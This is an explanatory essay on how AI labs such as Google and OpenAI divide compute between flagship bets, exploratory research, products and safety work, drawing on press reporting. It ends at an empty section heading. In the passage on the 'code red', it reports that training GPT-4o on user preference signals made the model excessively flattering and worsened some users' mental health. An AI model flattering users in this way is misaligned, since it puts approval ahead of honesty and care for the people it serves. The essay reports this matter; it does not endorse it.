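Shazeer has seen both systems, having left Google in 2021 and returned in 2024 to help lead Gemini. He said top-down allocation had increased collaboration and made it less common for five groups to build the same thing. In the Google video, he said it was much better to have one unified team than "five small, fragmented ones". Avoiding duplicate work saves compute even on projects without a threshold, since four of the five groups' experiments may add very little.

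It is harder to tell whether the merger gave Google better models than it would otherwise have had. Gemini briefly overtook its competitors in November 2025, but by August 2026 it had fallen behind again and Google had delayed its next flagship model, according to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026). Google allocated compute in much the same way throughout, so these swings are weak evidence for or against that approach.

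Google responded by concentrating further. Two people told Reuters that Sergey Brin, the company's co-founder, had urged key AI staff to commit fully to Gemini. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August and now has the final say on its major decisions. 智东西's *谷歌大调整内幕* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same reporting, adds that Google wants to centralise compute allocation for Gemini even more. *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Dean, whose memo began the process, is leaving to start his own lab.

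### When leaders back the wrong project

A leader's mistakes do more harm when a lab concentrates its GPUs on a few projects. If two executives choose five projects, a promising sixth may get nothing. A lab that lets 100 researchers choose their own projects may still have something to build on even if most of them are wrong.

Ioannis Antonoglou, who worked on Gemini, thinks Google made a mistake of this kind. He told Bloomberg that the company wasn't giving enough compute to post-training. He and a colleague, Misha Laskin, expected reinforcement learning to be the next frontier but weren't sure Google would pursue it. They left to found ReflectionAI in 2024, the year OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which it had trained with reinforcement learning. Antonoglou was right about the importance of reinforcement learning, though founders naturally say that their old employer missed something.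 Leaders who believe in large bets can also disagree about them, as OpenAI's leaders did with the senior researcher Jerry Tworek before he left.

Defenders of large bets reply that leaders can change their minds. Luan's portfolio allocator keeps moving resources as results come in, and OpenAI's leaders said in 2025 that they re-ranked its projects every one to two months. Dropping bad ideas early can save a lot of time. Suppose a lab has ten ideas, only one of which works. A full test takes three months, and the lab can run only one at a time. Testing the ideas in random order until one works takes 16.5 months on average. If the lab can recognise a bad idea after one month, the average falls to 7.5 months.

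But that requires evidence after one month, and a project with a sharp threshold doesn't provide any. The more literally a leader takes the threshold argument, the less she can learn from early results and the more she has to rely on judgement. Language models turned out to be a fairly easy case, because small runs gave some indication of what a large one would achieve. Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found in early 2020 that a model's prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows. A leader who bets on an idea without such a pattern may not know it has failed until the full run is over.

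Leaders also need researchers to tell them when something isn't working. Shazeer thinks Brain did this well, because a researcher who dropped a failing idea kept their compute credit and could use it on the next one. When leaders assign the chips, a researcher who admits failure may lose them, so hundreds of groups tell leaders that everything is going well and that they deserve more. Shazeer therefore wants Google to keep some bottom-up allocation alongside top-down allocation, even though, by Luan's account, Brain's system held him back more than anyone else.

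## The case for protecting exploratory research

Defenders of exploratory research argue that the next big advance may come from work that looks marginal now, and that a lab that gives GPUs only to methods that already work will miss it.

OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are a good example of why labs might protect exploratory research. Mark Chen told Core Memory in December 2025 that OpenAI had bet on them more than two years earlier, when the idea was "very unpopular". Pretraining and post-training were both working well, and people asked why the company should invest in anything else.

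Chen also said the people who do this work are hard to judge, because some of OpenAI's best researchers have huge numbers of ideas, many of them bad. Just as he starts to wonder whether such a person is worth it, they come up with something phenomenal. A manager who judged them by their average idea would take away their GPUs too early.

Jerry Tworek, who led the team behind the reasoning models, thinks the big labs no longer take enough risks of this kind. He left OpenAI in January 2026 after seven years. In an interview covered in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he said all the major labs are refining the same Transformer technology. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek* (2026), a summary of the interview, adds that he compared the problem to one in reinforcement learning, where an agent has to divide its time between "exploiting"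 the best action it knows and "exploring" others that might be better. Tworek thinks the industry now spends almost all its time exploiting.

### Refused requests at OpenAI

The most detailed complaints come from a February 2026 Financial Times story, which The Irish Times reprinted as *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*. Ten current and former employees said OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Several people close to the company said that in the preceding months, OpenAI had often refused compute credits to researchers who didn't work on language models, or had given them too few to test their ideas. A former senior employee said the company was somewhat willing, in theory, to do other research, but people outside the main projects felt like second-class citizens.

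The teams behind Sora, which OpenAI has since closed, and the image generator DALL-E also felt neglected. People familiar with the matter said OpenAI considered the teams' work less relevant to ChatGPT. Sam Altman had declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December.

The story shows that a number of people were unhappy, but it doesn't include a count of how often OpenAI refused requests. People who lost GPUs also have more reason to talk to a reporter than people who got them. Of the three departures the Financial Times links to the change, only Tworek's was clearly about resources. Two people familiar with Andrea Vallone's exit said she had an "impossible" mission to protect the mental health of users attached to ChatGPT. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company.

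Sora and DALL-E aren't good examples of exploration either, because OpenAI already knew it could build image and video generators. Those teams mostly lost out to other products.

### Tworek and Pachocki

Tworek wanted to work on continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning from new data without losing what it learned before. According to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he argues that current models get stuck after a failure because they have no good way to update their internal knowledge. People close to him told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders rejected his requests for more compute and staff, and that this led to a stand-off with Pachocki.

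Pachocki had a scientific reason to refuse. According to people familiar with the dispute, he disagreed with Tworek's specific approach and thought OpenAI's existing architecture, built around language models, was more promising.

In an April 2026 interview transcribed by The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, he agreed that continual learning is the goal but denied that OpenAI ignores it. He did not name Tworek. He said GPT-3 was exciting because it could learn from examples in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning, and that reinforcement learning teaches models to do this more efficiently. He said that scaling up pretraining and reinforcement learning had produced the most progress on continual learning so far.

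Tworek and Pachocki are partly talking about different things. In-context learning doesn't change the model's parameters. A model can read a company's manual and use it for the rest of a session, but it has to read the manual again next time. Tworek wants the parameters themselves to change. If models get good enough at keeping and rereading notes, the difference may not matter much, and Pachocki will have been right to save the GPUs.

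His refusal therefore doesn't prove that OpenAI neglects exploration. But he was judging a rival to the approach he had helped build, and Tworek had already led one unpopular project that succeeded. If Tworek couldn't get GPUs for another, a junior researcher with an equally strange idea probably has little chance.

Pachocki said OpenAI explicitly budgets a large part of its compute for the most scalable methods, even when this isn't the most efficient use at the time, because many smaller projects could otherwise together leave too little for the important ones. Defenders of exploration worry instead that the main project will use all of it.

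For other methods, OpenAI asks whether it understands them, whether they will scale, and whether it can build on them later. In the raw transcript in Chiang's *Decomposing OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning*, Pachocki recalls that OpenAI felt like an academic lab when he joined in 2017. He says it began to judge basic research ideas by whether they scale once it needed large computers. It is sensible to ask whether an idea will scale, but often the only way to find out is to scale it up, so a researcher may need GPUs to produce the evidence that would persuade leaders to grant them.

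Pachocki's best argument for putting the main line first is that OpenAI's models now help with the research, so a better model speeds up every project, including the exploratory ones. Suppose an exploratory project waits two months while the lab finishes a model that makes research 20% faster. Twelve months after the wait began, the project has caught up with where it would have been, and from then on it is ahead. But this works only if the project gets its GPUs back, and the lab could use the same argument to delay it again for each later flagship run.

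### What counts as exploration

Chen rejected the Financial Times' description of OpenAI. He repeated that research gets most of the compute and pointed to "hundreds of bottom-up projects" on questions beyond any single product.

He told Core Memory that exploration uses more compute than training the released models, and by exploration he meant the search for the next paradigm. But if exploration means all research apart from final training runs, it also includes testing a slightly better mix of pretraining data. The people who complained to the Financial Times were talking about research outside language models, and Tworek was talking about new ways for models to learn.

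Both sides could be telling the truth. Suppose a lab spends 10% of its research compute on final training runs, 85% on experiments with language models, and 5% on everything else. An executive can say that exploration gets nine times as much compute as final training runs, while a researcher who works on something other than language models can say that 95% of the compute is closed to her. The 10% is close to Denain and Wu's estimate for OpenAI in 2024, but OpenAI hasn't published anything that shows how it divides the other 90%.

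Chen's description of how he ranks projects suggests that much of this exploration stays close to the company's plans. He said it was important to keep "the core roadmap in focus" when comparing the 300 projects, and that work outside the stated priorities has to be "clearly number two". Such a rule allows hundreds of bottom-up projects, but most of them may be about better ways to train a language model.

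### Ideas that researchers never propose

Researchers also drop ideas that they expect leaders to refuse. In the summer of 2025, Andrew Dai, then at Google DeepMind, photographed a board game he was playing and asked Gemini who was winning. It couldn't tell, and neither could rival models. He became convinced that models needed to reason better about images. Bloomberg reports that he discussed the problem with colleagues, quickly concluded that he couldn't get enough compute to work on it at Google, and left to found a start-up.

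It isn't clear whether Dai ever made a formal request. If he didn't, his proposal wouldn't be among those Google's leaders turned down. They might believe they fund most good exploratory ideas because the people with the other ideas have stopped asking.

Tom McGrath, who left Google in 2023, told Bloomberg that access to chips draws people at the top labs towards the main model. Those who work on it get compute, promotion and a part in "the glory of the big training run", while others may get no chips at all. Some researchers therefore work on language models even though they are more interested in other topics. Leaders who look at what their staff propose will then overestimate enthusiasm for the main model.

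High pay may make this worse. Tworek said that researchers with so much to lose avoid risky projects and look for short-term wins. He also blamed the way labs are organised, because teams with fixed responsibilities find it hard to work on anything that cuts across those responsibilities. Reserving GPUs for exploration would not fix either problem. A researcher who expects a bad performance review after a failed project may leave the GPUs unused.

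Researchers also need to know that they will keep the chips they are promised, because a lab can't easily make up for a pause like Google's in 2024. Suppose exploratory projects have 5% of a cluster and a large run would take 100 days on the other 95%. Adding the exploratory chips to the run would shorten it to 95 days. The lab could replace the lost GPU hours by giving the researchers the whole cluster for about five days, but they couldn't do three months of work in that time, because each experiment depends on the results of the one before and people need time to think about what they found.

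Google sometimes finds chips for a researcher it wants to keep. Anna Goldie said Google offered her more compute when she was about to leave and start a company. That helps people who have investors ready to fund them, but a good idea can also come from someone who has no other offer.

McGrath, Dai and Goldie now work at start-ups that compete with big labs for researchers, so they have a reason to describe those labs as restrictive. Google says its process balances current needs with long-term research. But McGrath's account fits Dai's remark that researchers choose questions whose answers might go into the next Gemini.

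### How small a grant can be

The argument for funding many exploratory projects is that only one of them has to work. If a lab runs ten independent trials, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

or 65%. Most of the projects fail, but the programme as a whole probably succeeds.

This assumes that a small trial is large enough to show that a good idea is good. If half of the good ideas look useless at small scale, each trial has only a 5% chance of a visible success, and the figure for all ten falls to

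1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

or 40%. The lab also does some lasting damage, because it records good ideas as failures and people stop working on them.

Trials with larger grants reveal a greater share of the good ideas tested, but the lab can run fewer trials. The table shows four ways to divide one million GPU hours, which cost about $2 million at $2 each. In every case, one idea in ten is good. The share of good ideas that a trial reveals is an assumption.

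| Number of grants | GPU hours per grant | Good ideas that a trial reveals | Chance of at least one visible success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50,000 | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 200,000 | 100% | 41% |
| 2 | 500,000 | 100% | 19% |

The best grant size is roughly the one that gives the highest chance of recognising a good idea per GPU hour. Here, grants of 100,000 and 200,000 hours are about equally good by that measure, but the larger grant doesn't lead the lab to wrongly dismiss good ideas. Grants of 50,000 hours are much worse, although they let the lab support twice as many people as grants of 100,000. If OpenAI did give researchers too little compute to validate their work, it may have used that compute and learned almost nothing. In that case, it would have done better to refuse more researchers and give the rest enough compute.

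The right size depends on the idea. A researcher with a new way to filter training data might need only a small model, while one with a new architecture may have to show that its advantage grows with scale. She can save compute by testing at smaller sizes first and looking at the trend. Runs at a tenth and a third of the full size add only 43% to the compute needed for the full-size run, and if they look hopeless, she can skip the full-size run.

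The 65% also depends on the trials being independent. Suppose all ten ideas rely on one assumption about language models, which has a 20% chance of being true. If it is true, each idea works with probability 0.5, and if it is false, they all fail. Each idea still has a 10% chance of success, but the chance that at least one works is only about 20%. This is a reason to take Tworek's complaint about similar research seriously. Hundreds of projects that all improve the Transformer may protect a lab much less than the same number of independent projects would.

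The case for exploratory research depends on unusual ideas being reasonably likely to work. Ten independent projects with a 2% chance each have only an 18% chance of at least one success, slightly less than the ten related ones. Much of the disagreement between Tworek and Pachocki is about probabilities like these, which nobody can measure in advance.

The loss to the main model from funding exploratory research is easier to estimate than the benefit of that research. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's prediction error is roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. A flagship run with 5% less compute would therefore have an error only about a quarter of a percent higher. Small differences can matter when labs compete closely, and taking GPUs from the experiments that improve the main model might do more harm. Still, a modest expected benefit is enough to justify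 giving exploration a few percent of a lab's compute.

### What Tworek and Dai did next

Tworek founded Core Automation to develop learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and architectures that scale better than the Transformer, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation*. The company also wants to automate its own research. Sacra (2026), which analyses private companies, lists no commercial product for it as of May. In August, the company was trying to raise up to $500 million and had hired people from Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Axios (2026) reported.

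Dai's company, Elorian, launched in April with $55 million in funding at a valuation of $300 million, according to Bloomberg's *Former DeepMind Researchers Bet on Visual AI With New Startup* (2026). Jeff Dean, Dai's former boss, whose memo had led Google to concentrate its compute on Gemini, was one of the investors. Dai told Fast Company Middle East that Elorian's models beat Gemini 3 Pro on some visual reasoning benchmarks, but wouldn't name the benchmarks because competitors could then optimise for them. In early November, Elorian's model Glimpse was still a research preview with a waiting list for chat access, according to the jobs site Simplify.

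These sums give a rough idea of what it costs to pursue such ideas seriously. If Elorian spent half of its $55 million on GPUs at $2 an hour, it could run about 1,600 of them for a year. The full $55 million is 0.6% of the $9 billion that OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025, so a frontier lab could afford several projects of that size. The $500 million that Core Automation sought is 5.6%. The amount Tworek asked for at OpenAI isn't public, and a start-up's money also has to pay salaries, often for several years. But if he wanted anything close to $500 million, Pachocki was deciding on a large investment rather than a small exploratory grant.

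A lab could also leave exploration to start-ups and copy whatever works. Google may not need to wait for Elorian, since Fast Company Middle East reports that DeepMind is investing in models that reason over images directly. The best argument against relying on copying comes from Chen, who told Core Memory that the lab that finds a new paradigm gets to shape how the paradigm develops and understands the related research directions. He said this matters much more than being a few weeks ahead of a competitor.

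## The case for putting customers first

A lab can pay for large bets and exploratory research only while money keeps coming in, so some executives think customers should get GPUs first when there aren't enough. OpenAI made this argument in an infographic called the "Compute Flywheel", in which more compute leads to better products, which bring in more revenue, which helps buy more compute. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* described the infographic at the end of 2025. Investors still supply much of the money, but they are more willing to when a company's revenue is growing.

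Customers also show a lab what its models get wrong. Greg Brockman gave an example in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*. OpenAI's models did very well in programming competitions, but they had never been exposed to the messy code that companies work with, and OpenAI fell behind its competitors on coding tools. Around mid-2025, it set up a team to find the gaps and build training environments closer to real software work.

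A product that fails under load puts both the money and the feedback at risk. *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (2026) reports that Anthropic began limiting access to its tools at busy times in March 2026, and that in April its service was down for around 30 minutes a day. That month, Anthropic announced a $100 billion partnership with Amazon for more capacity. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, stopped accepting new subscriptions for its programming bot on April 20. But these failures probably do less harm during a general shortage, because frustrated customers may not find a competitor with GPUs to spare.

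### Lending research GPUs to a launch

OpenAI has taken GPUs from research for at least two launches. Brockman described both in an on-stage conference interview in June 2025, transcribed by the organiser (AI Engineer, 2025). The first was ChatGPT in 2022, which gained a million users in five days. The second was GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, which gained 100 million in five days, according to the interviewer. Brockman said OpenAI tries very hard not to take GPUs from research, because doing so is "mortgaging the future", but he thought it was worthwhile at such moments so that OpenAI could keep up with demand.

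He sounded less happy about it in a video at the end of that year. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that the image launch had forced "very painful decisions" and that OpenAI was "sacrificing the future for the present". By then OpenAI was under pressure from Google's new model and was defending its huge spending on data centres. Saying that its products were so popular that research was short of GPUs helped OpenAI with both problems.

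Sam Altman described such loans as exceptions. In a16z's *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, a podcast interview from autumn 2025, he said that OpenAI "almost always" gives scarce GPUs to research before products, except in "weird times" when a new feature goes viral. Yet Epoch AI's estimates suggest that serving took a much larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024. Altman may still be right that research wins most disputes, because OpenAI can give research first claim on spare GPUs while planning for customers to get a growing share of the total.

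Lending research GPUs to a launch for a few weeks can easily pay for itself. Suppose a lab moves 20,000 GPUs for four weeks. That is 13.4 million GPU hours, worth about $27 million at $2 an hour. If a new subscriber pays $20 a month and half of that covers the cost of serving them, the lab keeps $120 from each one who stays for a year. About 224,000 such subscribers would cover the $27 million, or one in every 450 people if the launch attracts 100 million. If only half of the money the lab keeps went back to research, repaying the loan would take about one in 220. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many GPUs it moved, but even a loan ten times as large might have paid off.

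Researchers don't get the four weeks back, though. The money arrives over a year, and the GPUs it buys arrive later. Fast growth shortens the wait. OpenAI's 17-fold growth in two years averages about 12% a month, so if all the new GPUs went to research, they could replace a loan of a tenth of the company's total within a month. But the new users need GPUs for as long as they stay, and if the lab gives the new GPUs to them instead, researchers permanently lose the ones they lent.

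The delay also affects some projects more than others. Suppose research has 100,000 GPUs and a flagship run is using 70,000 of them. Leaders are unlikely to interrupt that run, so a loan of 20,000 comes out of the remaining 30,000. Research as a whole loses a fifth of its GPUs, but the smaller projects lose two-thirds of theirs. They may get nothing in return even if the launch succeeds, since nobody has promised them a share of the revenue.

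### The code red

On December 1, 2025, Altman declared a "code red" and told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT. He called for a "surge" and told them to delay other work, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025). The delayed projects included advertising, AI agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse (Associated Press, 2025, citing the Wall Street Journal). Mark Chen said OpenAI had declared code reds before when it wanted everyone to focus on one topic (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025).

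*As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a blog post, reproduces the Journal's longer account of what led to the memo. Google's Gemini 3 had overtaken OpenAI's models on a popular leaderboard, and Anthropic had edged ahead among corporate clients. Altman had signed deals worth up to $1.4 trillion for data centres and chips, and the Journal's reporters warned that OpenAI might not be able to pay for them if it kept losing ground. This is a strong argument for putting customers first, because a lab that can't pay for its future GPUs will have fewer for research too.

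Altman put improving ChatGPT ahead of short-term revenue. He postponed several projects that OpenAI was counting on to help it break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025). One was advertising, which could have earned money from the majority of ChatGPT users, who don't pay. He was betting that a better free product would be worth more later than advertisements would be now.

The memo favored one side of an older disagreement, according to people familiar with the matter. Fidji Simo and Sarah Friar wanted more resources for ChatGPT. Many researchers cared more about technology that might lead to human-level AI, especially reasoning models, which need much more compute and are often too slow for everyday tasks like drafting an email. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the two aims didn't conflict, because the company plans to share the benefits through wide use of its tools.

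None of these reports includes the number of GPUs that moved between teams. The code red is therefore better evidence of how leaders wanted staff to spend their time than of a large transfer of compute.

The argument about feedback also has a weakness. Altman wanted OpenAI to make "better use of user signals", such as people's choices between two replies. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o heavily on these choices. People who worked on the model told the Journal that early versions barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but users loved them. Training on user signals also made the model so flattering that critics said it worsened some users' mental health problems. OpenAI later limited the influence of these signals on training, and says it balances them with expert review.

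Feedback is more useful when customers can tell whether the model has succeeded. A programmer finds out fairly quickly if code doesn't run, but someone choosing between two pleasant answers to a medical question may prefer the wrong one. A lab that gives GPUs to products in order to learn from users will therefore learn more from products whose users can recognize the model's mistakes.

### What happened to Sora's GPUs

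Altman had asked staff to pause side projects such as Sora for eight weeks. Less than four months later, OpenAI decided to close Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported on March 24 that OpenAI would shut down the iPhone app, the website and the API that let other companies use the model in their own software. OpenAI also dropped its plan to offer video generation inside ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). The week before, Simo had told employees that the company was pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and other work tools.

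OpenAI closed Sora in stages. Its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gives the closing dates as April 26 for the app and website and September 24 for the API. Some GPUs must therefore have kept serving API customers for months after the app closed.

Accounts differ on what OpenAI wanted the GPUs for. *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI's Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT* (Jin and Toonkel, 2026), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that OpenAI needed them to run coding and business products on a new model, code-named Spud. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day* and *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* repeat the Journal's reporting and don't confirm it independently. In its own statement, included in Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), OpenAI mentioned growing demand for compute and said the Sora researchers would continue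 to work on simulating the world to help develop robots.

Brockman gave Kantrowitz a more technical reason. He said Sora's models are "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT series, and that developing both is hard when compute is limited. OpenAI kept its image generator because it uses the GPT architecture, so improvements to one help the other. Brockman named two priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems, and said OpenAI wouldn't have enough compute even for those two.

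These explanations are compatible. Closing the app freed serving compute, which OpenAI could use for other customers. OpenAI also cancelled a training run for the video model it had planned for ChatGPT, which would have used research compute. Nobody seems to have said publicly which team got those GPUs. Some of Sora's research continued for robotics.

The Sora app probably used only a small part of OpenAI's compute. A person familiar with the matter told Jin and Toonkel that it was losing about $1 million a day. If all of that went on GPUs at $2 an hour, it would pay for about 21,000 of them, or 1.2% of the 1.7 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. This estimate is rough because the loss also depends on Sora's revenue and other costs, and we can't infer much from it about the compute used for training. OpenAI's researchers can see on an internal dashboard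 how many chips each group gets, and some were surprised by how many the Sora team had.

Putting customers first could not settle whether OpenAI should close Sora, because Sora still had customers. OpenAI had to choose between groups of customers, and its spokeswoman told the Journal that compute goes where it brings "the most long-term economic value". Sora's users had fallen from a peak of about a million to under 500,000. But Disney had agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI and was preparing to use a business version of Sora. Many Disney executives heard about the closure less than an hour before the public did, and the investment never went through. Dropping products this quickly may make it harder for a company to persuade other large customers to rely on it.

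OpenAI may also have changed its mind. Later in 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that the company planned to bring the model back. OpenAI can reassign GPUs fairly quickly, but Bill Peebles, who led Sora, announced in April that he was leaving (Bloomberg, *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company*, 2026).

### Cloud customers, search and DeepMind

Google has more uses for its chips than OpenAI does. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni told Bloomberg, in a May 2026 article that Advisor Perspectives reprinted, that "inside Google, every TPU has three suitors." Google Cloud rents chips to outside companies, the search business uses them to answer users, and Google DeepMind uses them to develop models. Some current and former employees said researchers sometimes feel they lose out to paying customers.

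Those customers have already signed up for a great deal of future capacity. Google Cloud's backlog, the value of contracted work it hasn't yet recorded as revenue, nearly doubled in one quarter to more than $460 billion. Not all of that is for AI chips. But Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the company was "compute constrained in the near term", so customers will already be waiting for many of the new chips.

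Pichai has said that leaders make sure Google DeepMind has what it needs to build cutting-edge models, "because it's a foundation for everything we do". Google was vaguer when it told Bloomberg how it balances customers' needs with long-term research. It said compute goes to "the most important priorities" but didn't explain which comes first when the two conflict.

Pichai and the unhappy researchers could both be right. His promise covers frontier models, which at Google means Gemini, so a researcher with an unrelated project could lose her chips to a cloud customer without Google breaking that promise. She could also lose them to Gemini. In 2024, Google paused some research because of a Gemini training run, not customer demand.

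### Selling chips to competitors

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and data centres, thinks Google failed to protect even Gemini. Kan and colleagues argued in the firm's August 2026 article that Google had sold enormous amounts of compute to Gemini's strongest competitors on long contracts and had no way to get it back for DeepMind. They estimate that more than 20% of all TPUs shipped from the third quarter of 2026 to the end of 2027 will be sold directly to Anthropic. That excludes the hundreds of thousands that Anthropic already rents and the many more that it and Meta have agreed to rent.

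SemiAnalysis sells research to investors, including the model behind this estimate, and a dramatic story about Google helps sell that research. It was also partly guessing from the change of leadership at DeepMind when it concluded that Thomas Kurian, the head of Google Cloud, had won an internal battle over chips. But Google openly supplies competitors, which Kurian has said is a natural consequence of being a "platform company".

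The size of Anthropic's share doesn't show how much DeepMind lost. If Google ordered extra chips because Anthropic had promised to buy them, DeepMind might have had no more chips without the deal. Long contracts make such orders safer because Google knows the chips will be paid for. But chip factories can't expand quickly. TSMC, the largest contract manufacturer of advanced chips, is running its best factories at full capacity and needs two to three years to build a new one. If Google could have bought the same number of chips without the deal, DeepMind could have used every TPU that Google sold to Anthropic.

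Google also gains if Anthropic does well. Anthropic said in April that Google would invest $40 billion to help it meet its need for compute. Selling chips to a competitor may be a sensible way for Alphabet's shareholders to profit from AI whether or not Gemini leads, but it is less comforting for researchers at DeepMind.

Kan and colleagues contrast Google with Meta and SpaceX, which they say rent out spare capacity but keep the right to take it back for their own researchers. An example shows why that right is valuable. Suppose a company can rent out a chip for three years at $2 an hour, or keep it for research that is currently worth $1 an hour. There is a one-in-four chance that a discovery after the first year will raise the value of the research to $6 an hour for the remaining two years. Keeping the chip is worth an average of $1.83 an hour, so a fixed contract at $2 is better. But if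 the company can rent out the chip and take it back after a year, the average rises to $2.67. The company could lower the rent to $1.20 and still do as well as with the fixed contract.

Customers who would accept those terms would be hard to find. A discovery that makes chips more valuable to DeepMind would probably make them more valuable to Anthropic too, so Google would want them back just when Anthropic needed them most. A frontier lab planning its next flagship run probably wouldn't agree to that, though a company renting chips for less urgent work might in return for a discount.

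OpenAI could return GPUs to research a few weeks after a launch, and it kept the revenue. Google can't take back chips it has sold, and the revenue goes to Google Cloud rather than DeepMind. SemiAnalysis expects Google Cloud's revenue from outside AI customers and TPU sales to reach close to $200 billion a year by the end of 2027, with operating margins in the high thirties of percent. That would be more than $70 billion in operating profit. A tenth of that would be more than $7 billion, not far below the $9 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research compute in 2025. But DeepMind will benefit only if Alphabet spends the money on research and there are still chips to buy.

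## The case for a guaranteed share for safety research

Safety researchers are at a disadvantage in a lab that gives GPUs to whoever brings in revenue, because few customers pay extra for their work. They study how AI models could cause serious harm and how to prevent it, which includes alignment, or making models do what their developers intend. Supporters of a guaranteed share want labs to set aside a fixed portion of compute for safety in advance, so that researchers don't have to compete with product teams each time they need GPUs.

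Suppose a lab has enough GPUs for one more project. A safety project would prevent $50 million of expected harm, but only $5 million of that harm would fall on the lab. A product feature would earn the lab $10 million. A manager who considers only the lab's interest will choose the feature every quarter if the numbers stay the same, so the safety project will get no GPUs even though it is worth half as much to the lab as the feature.

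Exploratory research can lose in the same way, but a lab keeps much of the benefit when exploration succeeds. A patient lab might therefore fund exploration generously and still spend too little on safety.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind on July 5, 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist, and Jan Leike, then head of alignment, gave themselves four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

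The plan needed a lot of compute because the team wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a very large scale. To test their methods, the researchers would also train misaligned models on purpose and check whether the methods detected them. Leike wrote on Twitter that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

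Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Leaders gave it a far smaller regular budget and routinely rejected its requests for flex compute. The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on getting a weaker model to control a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. A few days earlier, in a report that OODA Loop summarised, a person from the team had said that OpenAI often denied requests for even a fraction of the promised compute.

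Leike criticised the company under his own name, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that in recent months his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

Kahn's sources gave different accounts of when the team's trouble getting GPUs began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other board members fired Sam Altman and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever never returned to work, and the sources said nobody else on the team had enough influence to argue for its GPUs. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the start. If so, even Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, could not get OpenAI to deliver the compute it had publicly promised. Both accounts could be true. In either case, the team had to compete for GPUs in the usual way, which the pledge should have made unnecessary.

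OpenAI didn't comment to Kahn, but Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike on X. They thanked him and wrote that the company's safety work had to keep improving "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted to emphasise testing models in development over theories about how to control future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they didn't say whether the team had received its 20%. Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI had moved the team's work into its wider research organisation.

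The anonymous sources were mostly describing a dispute their side had lost, but they took a risk by talking, because OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Their main claim is fairly credible, since they agreed on it, Leike's public statement fits it, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a figure that contradicts it.

### What came out in 2026

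According to Tech Brew's summary of a New Yorker investigation from April 2026, the team got around 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the company's oldest hardware. The magazine drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, a competitor. Both men had fallen out with Altman. But Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI can't be the source of the figure, because he left years before the team existed.

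The age of the hardware matters because older chips do less work. Nvidia's A100 does about a third as many operations a second as its successor, the H100. If a team had 2% of a lab's GPUs, but its chips were all A100s and everyone else's were H100s, it would have only about 0.6% of the lab's computing power.

A month later, Elon Musk's lawyers called Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, as a witness in his lawsuit against the company. She said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products while she worked there, and that it would be hard to achieve its mission without the kind of work its disbanded safety teams did. On cross-examination, she agreed that commercial AI products needed a lot of compute but said it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", Piedmont Exedra reported. Her reported testimony doesn't include a figure for safety's share. The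 jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had neglected safety.

### How much compute the pledge covered

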